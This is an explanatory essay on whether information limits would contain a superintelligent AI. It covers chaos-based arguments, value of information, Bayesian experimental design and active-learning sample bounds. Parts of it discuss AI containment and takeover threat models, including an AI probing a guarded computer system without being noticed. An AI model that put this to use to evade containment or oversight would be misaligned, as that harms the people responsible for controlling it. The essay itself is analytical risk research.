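# Can an AI overcome a lack of information by running experiments?

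## Why might unpredictability hold an AI in check, and what do experiments change?

An information limit is a bound on what an agent can know or predict that comes from missing data, not from weak reasoning. Weather forecasters reach one after about ten days because, although they understand the physics of the atmosphere well, they do not know its present state precisely enough to predict further ahead. Some writers on AI risk argue that such limits would restrain even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. If they are right, missing data would help with containment, which means restricting an AI's access, information or resources to keep it from affecting the world in ways its operators have not approved.

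The usual answer is that a capable AI could run experiments to get the data. An experiment here is any action an agent takes at least partly to learn from the result, such as running a laboratory test, probing a computer system, or asking a person a question. Whether this answer succeeds depends on what the agent does not know, and why.

### The argument from unpredictability

Stripped down, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

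1. To take control of events, an agent has to predict what its actions will bring about.
2. Much of the world, people included, is unpredictable beyond a short time.
3. More intelligence does not make it predictable.
4. So even a very capable AI could control events only to a limited degree.

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, traces an early form of the argument that unpredictability limits AI to Anderson in 2010 and Lawrence in 2016. They argue that in a complex environment an agent must use exponentially more resources to weigh the growing number of possible outcomes, so extra intelligence soon adds little. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* draws the strongest conclusion, that "there is no risk of a runaway AI", because physics stops any growing intelligence from improving its predictions past some point. Its example is that an AI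 could not outsmart people with extremely accurate long-range weather forecasts. That is true, but it doesn't rule out plans that don't need such forecasts.

The best-developed form of the argument that unpredictability would hold an AI in check is *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Heninger and Johnson start from Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and so could see the future as plainly as the past. If the world were that predictable, enough intelligence would bring success at anything. They argue that even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory, limited only by the laws of physics, would fall far short of Laplace's intellect.

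Chaos might limit what an AI can predict. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a limited time. This can happen even in a fully deterministic system, where the same state always leads to the same future, because determinism does not guarantee predictability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Instruments have finite precision, computer solutions carry numerical error, and outside forces disturb the system. At the scale of atoms, quantum uncertainty also limits precision, and no engineering can remove that limit. According to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an error the size of an atom ruins the forecast for an idealised pinball table within 12 bounces.

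Because the error grows exponentially, the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead one can predict a system to a stated accuracy, grows only logarithmically with the precision of the starting measurement. Each tenfold gain in precision extends the horizon by the same amount. Heninger and Johnson describe tasks with this kind of limit as having a "low ceiling". *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion AI Impacts page written mainly by Heninger and Johnson, compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and machines play chess far better than people do. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot several bounces ahead, and no machine will ever be able to.

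Some features of chaotic systems remain predictable. Forecasters cannot predict the weather on a particular day three months away, but they know the climate. Similarly, the statistics of a simple chaotic system's motion are reliable even when its details are not. Heninger and Johnson add that in harder cases the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on the system's starting state.

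The claim matters most for people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that this chaos typically magnifies small errors in less than a second. Where a brain's behaviour is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would soon diverge from the original. An AI could not then rehearse a conversation on a simulated person, pick the sentence that worked, and use it on the real one. It is less clear how far this protects anybody. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong claim, that human behaviour is unpredictable altogether, "clearly false", and defends only the weaker claim that some aspects of it are. Heninger and Johnson also did not carry out what they call an obvious check, looking at how well the most capable human brainwashers do. Con artists manage without simulating their victims' neurons, by using rules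 of thumb and watching how the victim responds.

Heninger and Johnson also make three large concessions. Many systems that people care about involve so many variables that it is hard to prove whether they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes redesign a system so that the chaos disappears or stops mattering, as city planners try to do with traffic. And an agent can sometimes control which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. Cloud seeding gives people some influence over weather they cannot forecast, though anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust the inputs daily as new uncertainty built up. AI Impacts concludes that there are fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones, and suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce chaos, since plans work better in a less chaotic world. The last two concessions weaken premise 1, because they describe agents that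 achieve their goals without a long-range forecast.

### Does intelligence help less with long-term goals?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a related argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI may far surpass people at processing information, but argue that this advantage shrinks as goals become more distant. Forecasting error rises with the time horizon until it levels off, and beyond that point a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that "an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO".

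They have in mind a contest between an AI that pursues long-term goals and people who have AI tools for short-term work such as writing code. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other staffed entirely by AI. They doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage.

Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and economists about 1, while mayors averaged 0.6 and members of parliament 0.7. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, and they do not. This evidence is weak, because in the same data the scores of chief executives rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest, close to the 0.9 of lawyers and judges.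 If bigger firms involve longer and more complex decisions, as Barak and Edelman's own account suggests, that trend counts against their argument. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a mind well outside the human range.

AI Impacts agrees with part of this. Heninger and Johnson want the horizon to reflect how chaotic a system is as well as how many years ahead one is looking. They also deny that the best possible performance in a chaotic setting takes less skill, because it is hard to find good rules of thumb and know when to apply them. Instead, they think each further increment of intelligence brings less benefit. If leaders must trade some intelligence for, say, charisma, that would explain the Swedish scores just as well. They think it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could hold their own against a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things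 that are not inherently unpredictable.

### Does the argument prove too much?

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, tests the argument from chaos by replacing "superintelligence" with "humans". The argument then becomes that chaos is common, planning needs prediction, and chaotic systems can't be predicted, so humans cannot achieve much by planning. Humans plainly do, so the argument needs a further premise: that they have already found most of the regularity worth finding, and a cleverer agent would have little left to exploit. This is hard to show, because the premise must be consistent with the progress people still expect to make by themselves, and it must rule out every way of going around a chaotic system or altering it.

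This refutes the boldest version of the argument. It is a weaker objection to Heninger and Johnson, who claim ceilings on particular tasks and say that many other tasks leave ample room above the human level. The dispute with them is about how close people are to the ceiling, which is an empirical question, and Sotala has some evidence on it. In a forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, probably without weighing vastly more factors. Prediction has real limits, but people have often mistaken their own limits for them. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere.

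In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one commenter objects to Premise 1, arguing that predicting a system and controlling it are different problems, and that fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. A cyclist cannot predict each wobble a minute ahead but corrects it when it happens. Heninger grants that expert pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. Another commenter points out that an AI could be dangerous without overcoming the physical limits on prediction, because it would only have to outperform people, who face the same chaos with slower reactions.

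### What changes when an agent can act

Premise 3 is most convincing when the amount of data is fixed, but an agent that can act may be able to collect more.

A third participant in the *You can't predict a game of pinball* discussion gives an example with invented numbers, in which the medical literature puts the chance that spinach causes some condition between 30% and 70%. An AI that read every document ever written, and matched grocery receipts to medical records, might narrow the range to between 56% and 68%, but it would need instruments and direct measurements to do better. The commenter infers that people can control an AI by controlling its information, without understanding its workings, just as one need not understand the fire, only "the fuel supply". Yet the same commenter grants that an AI with large numbers of wet labs, the kind that handle chemicals and living cells, "could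 develop arbitrary things". On that account, the AI is held back by a lack of access to laboratories, and the world itself may be perfectly learnable.

People disagree about how far an AI could get without new experiments, by thinking harder about existing records. Experiments also have limits, because real life, as Barak and Edelman observe, can't be reset like a game. A chess program can try a move, return to the same position and try another, but a failed experiment in the real world may use up the only chance or change the thing under study.

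Much also depends on why the agent is ignorant. Four reasons are worth keeping apart:

- Nobody has collected the data. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because it is hard to measure what goes on inside a fault, and here an experiment helps directly, if the agent can get an instrument to the right place.
- The data are noisy, meaning that repeated measurements of the same thing vary. More measurements help, but slowly: with independent errors, halving the uncertainty of an average takes four times as many.
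- The dynamics are chaotic. Finer measurement extends the prediction horizon a little and never abolishes it, though trials may still reveal the system's statistics or the places where a small push steadies it.
- People react. Traders hunt for patterns in prices and act on what they find, which tends to destroy the pattern, so an experiment shows how people behaved during the test and may not show how they will behave once they have adapted.

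Heninger and Johnson argue mainly from chaos, while the commenter with the fuel supply points to data that nobody has collected. An AI with a laboratory could collect much of the missing data, but it would still face nearly all of the difficulty caused by chaos. Which kind of difficulty a problem poses can also depend on the observer. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance and epistemic when it comes from ignorance. The uncertainty in a coin toss looks aleatoric to a person watching, but it is epistemic for a robot with a fast enough camera, because the robot can measure the spin and work out how the coin will land.

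### How an experiment changes a belief

Probability theory defines exactly what it means to learn from a result. Suppose a man who sometimes sleeps badly suspects his evening coffee. Before seeing any evidence, he thinks the suspicion is as likely to be true as false, so his prior probability is 1/2. His probability after seeing the evidence is called the posterior. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false.

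We can measure how much he has left to learn in bits. If he thinks both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, he has one bit of uncertainty, and learning the answer for certain removes all of it. In general, if he gives "yes" a probability *p*, his uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

His diary records bad sleep after 80% of the evenings with coffee and 20% of the evenings without. But he drinks coffee only after hard days at work, about one day in three, so the hard days may be spoiling his sleep while the coffee does nothing. The diary would contain the same percentages under either explanation, so it doesn't change the odds, and the full bit of uncertainty remains however many years it covers. This is a simple example of an information limit, which no reader of the diary could overcome by being clever.

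Keeping the diary is observation, since it only records what happened. Suppose he instead tosses a coin each evening and drinks coffee only on heads. That is an intervention, because he sets the variable himself, and the toss doesn't depend on what sort of day he has had. He should still sleep badly after 80% of the coffee evenings if coffee is to blame, but after only 40% if work is, since two thirds of those evenings now follow easy days. One bad night after coffee doubles the odds that coffee is to blame, which raises his probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers his uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.92. Three in a row raise the probability to 8/9 and leave about half a bit of uncertainty. If he had slept well after the first coffee evening, the probability would have fallen to 1/4.

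## How does an agent work out what an experiment is worth?

Decision theorists value an experiment by the decisions it could change. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it decides. The man with the diary, for example, still has about half a bit of uncertainty after three bad nights on coffee. If he would give up coffee on finding that it spoils his sleep, a few more evenings of tossing a coin may be worth the trouble. But if he would drink it anyway, they are worth nothing to him, however much he learns.

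### Perfect and imperfect information

The standard definitions go back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Suppose an agent is weighing a plan that gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. The agent gives success a probability of 0.6, and doing nothing gains 0. The expected gain from going ahead is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so without further information the agent goes ahead.

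Now give it an oracle that is never wrong. Six times in ten the agent would learn that the plan will succeed, and would go on to collect 100. The other four times it would do nothing and get 0. It expects 60 with the oracle and 20 without, so perfect information is worth 40. In general, if *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* when the truth is *s*, and E is the average over what the agent thinks possible,

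value of perfect information = E[maxₐ *u*(*a*, *s*)] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

The first term lets the agent choose after it knows the truth, and the second makes it choose before.

Real tests make mistakes. Take one that is right 80% of the time, whether the plan would succeed or fail. The agent expects a favourable result with probability 0.56, and such a result would raise the probability of success to 0.86. An unfavourable result would lower it to 0.27, at which point going ahead would lose 45 on average. So the agent proceeds only after a favourable result. That gives it an expected payoff of 40, against 20 without the test, and the test is worth 20. The formula is the same, except that the agent now chooses after seeing a result *y* that tells it only part of the truth:

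value of a test = E[maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *y*]] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

The value of perfect information is the most that any experiment can be worth, and the agent can calculate it before designing one. No experiment on whether this plan will succeed can be worth more than 40. The limit is lower when the agent is already confident. If success had a probability of 0.95, perfect information would be worth only 5, because it would change the decision just one time in twenty. This weakens the claim that missing data would constrain an AI, because an agent can lack many facts and lose little if few of them would change what it does.

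### Why a little information can be worthless

If the test were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth 0, because neither result would give the agent a reason to change its plan. After a favourable result, the probability of success would be 0.69, and the agent would go ahead, as it would have done without the test. After an unfavourable result, the probability would be exactly 0.5, so the plan's average payoff would be 0 and the agent would gain nothing by dropping it. The test would still carry some information, but on average it would remove only about 0.03 of the agent's initial 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

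A test with accuracy *q*, between 0.5 and 1, is worth 100*q* − 60 or zero, whichever is larger. A test that is at most 60% accurate is therefore worth nothing, and each percentage point above that adds 1. Unlike the number of bits a test provides, its value depends on whether the result can move the agent's belief past the probability at which a different action becomes best, which here is 0.5.

One experiment can even be more useful than another while removing fewer bits of uncertainty. For example, an instrument might give no reading 99 times in 100 but always be right when it gives one. It would remove 0.01 bits on average, about a third of what the 60% test removes. But it would be worth 0.4, because one time in a hundred the agent would get perfect information.

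| Experiment | Uncertainty removed, on average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, never wrong | 0.97 bits | 40 |
| Test that is right 80% of the time | 0.27 bits | 20 |
| Test that is right 60% of the time | 0.03 bits | 0 |
| Instrument that gives a perfect reading 1% of the time | 0.01 bits | 0.4 |

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that the first small amount of information is worthless under conditions that look fairly mild. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) explains these conditions. The original theorem assumes finitely many states of the world and finitely many possible results. As the amount of information rises from zero, the probabilities of the results must change smoothly, and the agent's best action after any result must stay close to the one it would choose with no information. The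 value of information then starts out flat. Unless the information is useless in any quantity, its value must rise more steeply later, so a second amount of information can be worth more than the first.

When a doctor is choosing a dose, a faint hint moves the best dose slightly, but a slight error near the best dose does almost no harm, so acting on the hint gains almost nothing. In the example of the plan, the agent has only two actions, so a faint hint doesn't change its choice. One 60% test is therefore worth 0, but two independent tests together are worth 4.8, because two unfavourable results bring the probability of success down to 0.4 and the agent then drops a plan that would lose money on average. An agent in this position should run enough tests that the results could change its decision, or run none. Radner and Stiglitz drew a similar conclusion for markets, where they expected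 people to avoid buying information in small quantities and to specialise in producing it.

The conditions fail when an agent gives success a probability of exactly 0.5 and so is indifferent between going ahead and doing nothing. For that agent, even a 51% test is worth 1. The theorem also does not apply to the instrument with the rare readings, because any reading makes the agent certain. Chade and Schlee still conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in a very general model.

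*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that the value of a given amount of information depends heavily on which experiment supplies it. Suppose we measure the amount by how far beliefs move on average. If the agent gets the experiment that best suits its decision at each amount, even a small amount of information always has some value, and each further increment adds no more than the one before. If it gets the least suitable experiment instead, a small amount is almost always worthless. An agent that designs its own experiments is closer to the first case, as long as it has access to something like an instrument that rarely gives a result but is never wrong when it does.

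### Can free information hurt?

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anybody should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A gambler can work out a horse's chances from the jockey's name alone, or from that and many other facts, and both calculations may be correct. I. J. Good answered ten years later by proving that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

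The proof is short. Split each action's expected payoff according to the result of the test. With the 80% test, going ahead contributes +40 from the cases with a favourable result and −20 from those with an unfavourable one, while doing nothing contributes 0 in both. Without the test, the agent has to pick one action for all cases, and the better total is 40 − 20 = 20. With the test, it can pick the better number in each case, which gives 40 + 0 = 40. If *f*(*a*, *y*) is what action *a* contributes when the result is *y*, then, summing over the results,

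Σ maxₐ *f*(*a*, *y*) ≥ maxₐ Σ *f*(*a*, *y*).

Choosing case by case can't do worse on average, because the agent can still make the same choice every time. The two sides are equal when one action is at least as good as any other whatever the result, as happened with the 60% test.

Good's theorem is about expectations. An agent that follows the 80% test will wrongly abandon a good plan 12% of the time, and on those occasions it would have done better without looking. The theorem also assumes that observing costs nothing and does not affect the plan's chances. Each assumption can fail:

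- The test may cost more than it is worth, which here means more than 20.
- The result may come late. If the possible gain and loss both halve while the agent waits, the 80% test brings its expected payoff to 20, which it could have had by acting at once.
- Somebody may notice. If the test alerts a person whose resistance cuts the plan's chance of success from 0.6 to below 0.4, the agent would have done better not to test, even though the test is as accurate as before. An AI that probes a guarded computer system runs this risk.

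Information can also hurt a group when everyone receives it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy one of their two equal harvests, but not which. They can agree to share the surviving harvest, so that each is sure of half. If a forecaster announces which field will flood before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. If both farmers are cautious, they would pay beforehand to keep the forecast secret.

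Another exception applies to agents that can't assign a single probability to an outcome and think only, for example, that the chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.7. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for such agents under the plausible theories of how they should decide.

### Choosing experiments for information alone

Often an agent does not yet know what decisions an answer will serve. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley dealt with the case where, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* puts it, the purpose is "simply to gain knowledge about a phenomenon". He proposed to choose the experiment with the largest expected information gain, which is the average drop in the agent's uncertainty. If θ is the unknown, *y* the result, and H the uncertainty in bits, the expected information gain of an experiment is

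H(θ) − E[H(θ | *y*)].

Swapping the unknown and the result gives the same number, H(*y*) − E[H(*y* | θ)]. This form shows that an experiment is informative when the agent can't predict the result now but could if it knew the truth. For the 80% test, the agent has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the result. Even if it knew the truth, 0.72 bits would remain, because the test makes random errors. The agent can therefore expect to learn 0.27 bits from the test. A coin toss is about as hard to predict, but the agent would learn nothing about the plan from it.

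Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review how to turn this into a procedure. The unknown need not be a physical constant. It can be the best setting of a machine, or the predictions that the agent will need later. The usual procedure is a loop, which the example can illustrate with a choice between the 80% test and the 60% test:

1. The agent states a model. This consists of a prior probability for each possible truth and, for every experiment it could run, the probability of each result given each truth.
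2. It simulates outcomes. In 1,000 imagined worlds the plan would succeed in 600 and fail in 400. The 80% test gives a favourable result in 480 of the 600 and in 80 of the 400.
3. It scores each experiment. A favourable result from the 80% test would leave 0.59 bits of uncertainty and an unfavourable one 0.85, or 0.70 on average. The agent started with 0.97, so the test scores 0.27. The 60% test scores 0.03.
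4. It runs the experiment with the highest score.
5. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the posterior becomes the prior for the next round.

The scores change from round to round. Repeating the 80% test would bring another 0.22 bits after an unfavourable result, but only 0.14 after a favourable one. An agent that cares about the payoff can use the same loop but score experiments by their value. After a favourable result, a second test is worth nothing to it, because even a contradictory result would only bring the probability back to 0.6, and the agent would still go ahead. After an unfavourable result, a second test is worth about 7.

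With two possible truths and two possible results, the agent can calculate the score with simple arithmetic. When results can take any value on a scale, it has to estimate the score by sampling, and for each imagined result it must sample again to estimate how likely that result was overall. According to Rainforth and colleagues, this nesting was a major reason why people seldom used the method. With the basic technique, halving the typical error takes eight times as much computation, compared with four times for ordinary sampling. Newer techniques also need only four times as much. Researchers have applied Bayesian design in psychology, drug discovery and quantum physics, and have adapted it to help language models choose questions.

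### Planning more than one experiment ahead

The loop's flaw is that it picks the best next experiment without considering later ones. Suppose the 60% test costs 1 each time. An agent that looks one step ahead never runs it, because a single test is worth 0. An agent that looks two steps ahead runs one test, goes ahead with the plan if the result is favourable, and runs a second test if it is not. On average, it spends about 1.5 and gains 4.8, for a net gain of 3.3.

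Scoring experiments by information has the same problem. A sensor might detect perfectly whether the plan will succeed, but if the agent doesn't know how it is wired, a lit lamp is equally likely to mean success or failure. Reading the sensor or checking the wiring alone then removes no uncertainty about the plan, while doing both removes all of it. An agent with time for two experiments that scores them one at a time would skip both and run the 60% test twice, gaining a total of 0.05 bits out of a possible 0.97. Scientists avoid this mistake when they spend weeks calibrating an instrument before they measure anything of interest.

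Planning the whole sequence exactly takes a lot of computation because the agent must prepare for every possible result. With ten possible experiments and ten possible results for each, one step has 100 branches and five steps have 10 billion. If the results are continuous, the branches can't be listed at all. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) therefore uses an approach that has become common in the field. Before the real experiment starts, a neural network is trained on many simulated ones to learn a policy, a rule that takes the results so far and returns the next experiment. The training rewards the total information gained over the sequence. Once trained, the network chooses almost instantly, whereas *Step-DAD* (2025) reports that the standard loop is often too slow to run in real time. Rainforth and colleagues report that such policies also choose better experiments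 than the one-step loop does.

The advantage is not consistent across tasks. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared the main methods on eight tasks, giving each method 12 hours of training on identical hardware, and no method was best on every task. On several tasks, a well-tuned list of experiments fixed in advance did about as well as policies that adapted to the results. One adaptive method often did worse than choosing experiments at random. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest that its training, which rewarded only the immediate gain from each experiment, may be partly to blame. Methods that gained similar amounts of information sometimes produced data that differed a good deal in how accurately the unknown could be estimated from it. In practice, as in the example, the number of bits gained does not always match how useful the data is.

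On a task in which a policy decides where to measure in order to locate hidden sources, telling the policy which step it had reached raised one method's information gain from about 8 bits to about 21. The step matters because an experiment's value depends on how many experiments remain. The 60% test, for example, is worth buying only if a second test can follow.

### Designs built on a wrong model

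Every score in the loop comes from the agent's own model. Suppose the agent believes its test is 80% accurate, but the results are no better than coin tosses. It will value the test at 20 and act on the results. It will go ahead with half of the good plans and half of the bad ones, for an average payoff of 10, when ignoring the test would have brought 20. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because it concerns the payoff the agent expects, which is wrong here.

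A wrong model also affects which data the agent collects. The clearest case comes from classical optimal design, which predates Lindley and looks for the measurements that estimate a model's parameters most precisely. Suppose a grower wants to know how much a crop's yield rises with each unit of fertiliser, and assumes that the relation is a straight line. She can apply any amount between 0 and 10. If each measurement has independent noise with variance σ², the variance of her estimated slope is

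σ² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²,

where *xᵢ* is the amount in trial *i* and *x̄* is the average amount. To make the slope precise, she should make the sum in the denominator as large as she can, which means putting half of the trials at 0 and half at 10. Every trial then lies 5 units from the average and contributes 25 to the sum. If she spaces a large number of trials evenly, they contribute 25/3 on average. Measuring only at the two ends therefore cuts the variance to a third, and she gets the same precision from a third as many trials.

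But suppose yield rises up to 5 units of fertiliser and then falls back to its starting level by 10, because too much harms the plants. The trials at 0 and 10 give the same average yield, so the grower concludes that fertiliser has no effect. More trials at those two levels would make her more confident but could never correct the mistake, since a straight line can pass through any two points whatever happens between them. Evenly spaced trials would have shown the yield rising and then falling.

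Bayesian design has the same weakness. Rainforth and colleagues note that for a straight-line model, measurements at the extremes always give the most information about the line's coefficients, whatever the prior. The agent assigns probabilities to different straight lines, but not to the possibility that the relation isn't straight. In adaptive experiments, it may therefore keep choosing similar experiments and never collect the data that would expose the mistake. More computing power makes the agent better at finding the best design under its model, which in the grower's case is the design that hides the curve. So running experiments can overcome a lack of information only if the agent takes seriously the possibility that its model is wrong.

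Some recent work tries to make designs more robust. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces Bayes' rule, for both choosing experiments and learning from them, with a form of updating that is less sensitive to errors in the model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) guards against the worst case, and chooses at random from a range of designs instead of committing to a single best one.

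The grower has a less demanding remedy. If she moves a fifth of her trials to the middle, at 5 units, the variance of her slope estimate rises by 25%, but she can detect a curve if the yield there lies well off the line between the two ends. She would still miss a wave that crosses the line at all three measuring points.

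## How much faster does an agent learn when it chooses its own data?

An engineer wants to find the load at which a certain kind of bracket breaks, to within a kilogram. The brackets are identical, and the breaking load is between 0 and 1 tonne, so a kilogram is a thousandth of the range. Each test shows only whether a bracket held or broke. She needs about 10 tests if she chooses the loads, but if she tests at random loads, she needs on the order of 1,000 before some are likely to fall within a kilogram of the breaking load.

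She does it by bisection. She tests the first bracket at 500 kg. If it holds, the breaking load is higher, so she tries 750 kg next, and if it breaks, she tries 250 kg. Each test halves the interval that contains the breaking load, so after ten tests the interval is about 0.98 kg wide.

Researchers call learning active when the learner chooses which data to obtain, and passive when the data are drawn at random. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses the threshold as its classic example. To reach an error of ε, a passive learner needs about 1/ε answers and an active one about log₂(1/ε). To find the breaking load to within a gram, the engineer would need about a million random tests but only 20 chosen ones. The difference comes from expected information gain. Testing the middle of the remaining interval, which is called bisection,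 always gives one bit of information, while late in the search she could nearly always predict the result of a random test. She can't do better than bisection in the worst case, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities.

Some searches don't allow halving. Suppose a machine shakes dangerously at just one of 1,000 possible speeds. Each quiet speed rules out only itself, so an unlucky agent needs 999 tests. A combination lock is secure for the same reason. Wang and Dughmi show that when the unknown is an interval that may be arbitrarily narrow, an active learner gets no exponential saving in the worst case. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn against reading too much into such bounds, because active learning often does bring an exponential saving in the limit. If the machine shakes over a band of speeds, once the agent has found one speed in the band, it can find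 the edges by bisection.

The saving can also depend on whether the agent can run any test it likes. Suppose a straight line on a chart of two ingredients separates brittle alloys from tough ones. Wang and Dughmi show that an agent that can make any mixture needs a number of tests that grows only as log(1/ε). An agent that can test any sample in an existing stock, but can't make new ones, may need about 1/ε, which is exponentially more. In the worst case, the samples lie along a curve, and for each one there is a possible line that separates it from all the others. Testing a sample then rules out only that sample as the odd one out, as with the shaking machine.

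### What noise costs

Now suppose the engineer's sensor gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. She can repeat each test and go with the majority. About 130 repeats reduce the chance that the majority is wrong to 1%, so ten questions take about 1,300 tests. (The chance of getting at least one of the ten wrong is then nearly 10%. To reduce that to 1%, she needs about 230 repeats of each.) She needs more tests than she would with a reliable sensor, but choosing them still saves her many. Going from a kilogram to a gram takes another 1,300 tests, while a passive learner would still need about a thousand times as many as before.

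Repeating every question is a crude method. Each reading gives at most about 0.03 bits, like the 60% test in the earlier example, so any method needs at least about 340 readings to collect ten bits reliably. In *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) credit Burnashev and Zigangirov with showing in 1974 that a threshold can be learned exponentially faster even with this kind of noise.

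The figure of 130 follows from a general rule about noise. If independent measurements have variance σ², the average of *n* of them is typically off by about σ/√*n*. To tell apart two options whose true averages differ by Δ, an agent has to make that error small compared with Δ, so the number of measurements it needs is

*n* ≈ *c* σ²/Δ².

The constant *c* depends on how sure the agent wants to be. For a 1% chance of picking the worse option, *c* is about 11 measurements of each option. Suppose a chemist compares two catalysts, and the yield varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If one catalyst is better by 1 point, she needs about 270 runs of each to tell which one. If it is better by 0.1 points, she needs about 27,000. Halving the noise cuts either number to a quarter. This rule is also why online platforms need so many users to detect small effects.

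### When the exponential saving disappears

Real brackets differ from one another, so the engineer might instead look for the load above which most brackets break. Suppose half of them break at 500 kg and 50.1% at 501 kg. A test at 501 kg then gives the right answer only 50.1% of the time. Its advantage over a coin toss is a hundredth of the faulty sensor's, so by the noise rule she needs 10,000 times as many repeats, or about 1.3 million. Bisection still leads her to the right loads, but the last few questions take far more tests than all the earlier ones together.

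*Activized Learning* gives a lower bound that covers the cases in between. Let ε now be how much more often the agent's rule errs than the best possible rule. In the worst case, the number of questions grows at least as fast as the larger of

ε^(2/κ − 2) and log(1/ε).

The number κ describes how gradually the answers approach a coin toss near the boundary. If they stay clearly better than a coin toss right up to the boundary, as with the faulty sensor, κ is 1 and the bound grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. For the varying brackets, κ is 2 and the bound grows as 1/ε. As κ increases, the bound approaches 1/ε². *Activized Learning* (2011) credits the result to earlier work by Hanneke and by Castro and Nowak.

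The saving can also disappear when the answers contain no noise, if none of the rules the agent considers is correct. Suppose a doctor has to choose one of two drugs for everybody, although some patients do better on the first and some on the second. To find out which drug suits more people, to within a small error ε, she needs about 1/ε² patients, because she is estimating a proportion. Choosing which patients to examine doesn't help if she can't use one patient's result to predict another's.

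Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved a general lower bound. If the best rule available to the agent errs at a rate η, there are situations in which any agent needs at least about η²/ε² questions to get within ε of that rate. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, raised the bound to about

*d*η²/ε²,

where *d*, known as the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the available rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. It measures how flexible the rules are. The bound holds when η is at most 1/4 and ε at most half of η. The corresponding bound for a passive learner is *d*η/ε², so choosing the questions saves at most a factor of about η. With *d* = 10, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants, that means 1,000 questions instead of 10,000. Halving ε quadruples both numbers.

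To prove the bound, Beygelzimer and colleagues construct a problem with one very common case, whose answer is obvious, and several rare cases, whose answers are nearly random. An active learner can skip the common case that a passive learner keeps seeing, which accounts for the factor of η, but it still has to ask about the rare cases as often as the noise rule requires.

Kääriäinen concluded that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning". For about two decades, it remained unclear whether active learning always brings at least the smaller saving. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke proved that it does. For every set of rules, the best active method needs fewer answers than passive learning when ε is small, and the dominant term in the number of answers is smaller by a factor proportional to η.

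Savings in practice have been modest. Beygelzimer and colleagues trained a program to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and it used less than a third of the labels and did about as well as a passive learner. On five other standard data sets, a second version of their method used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate was 3 percentage points lower than the passive learner's on one set and within a point on the rest. Active learning "sometimes helps but often doesn't", as Mussmann and Dasgupta (2022) sum up the field's experience in *Constants Matter*.

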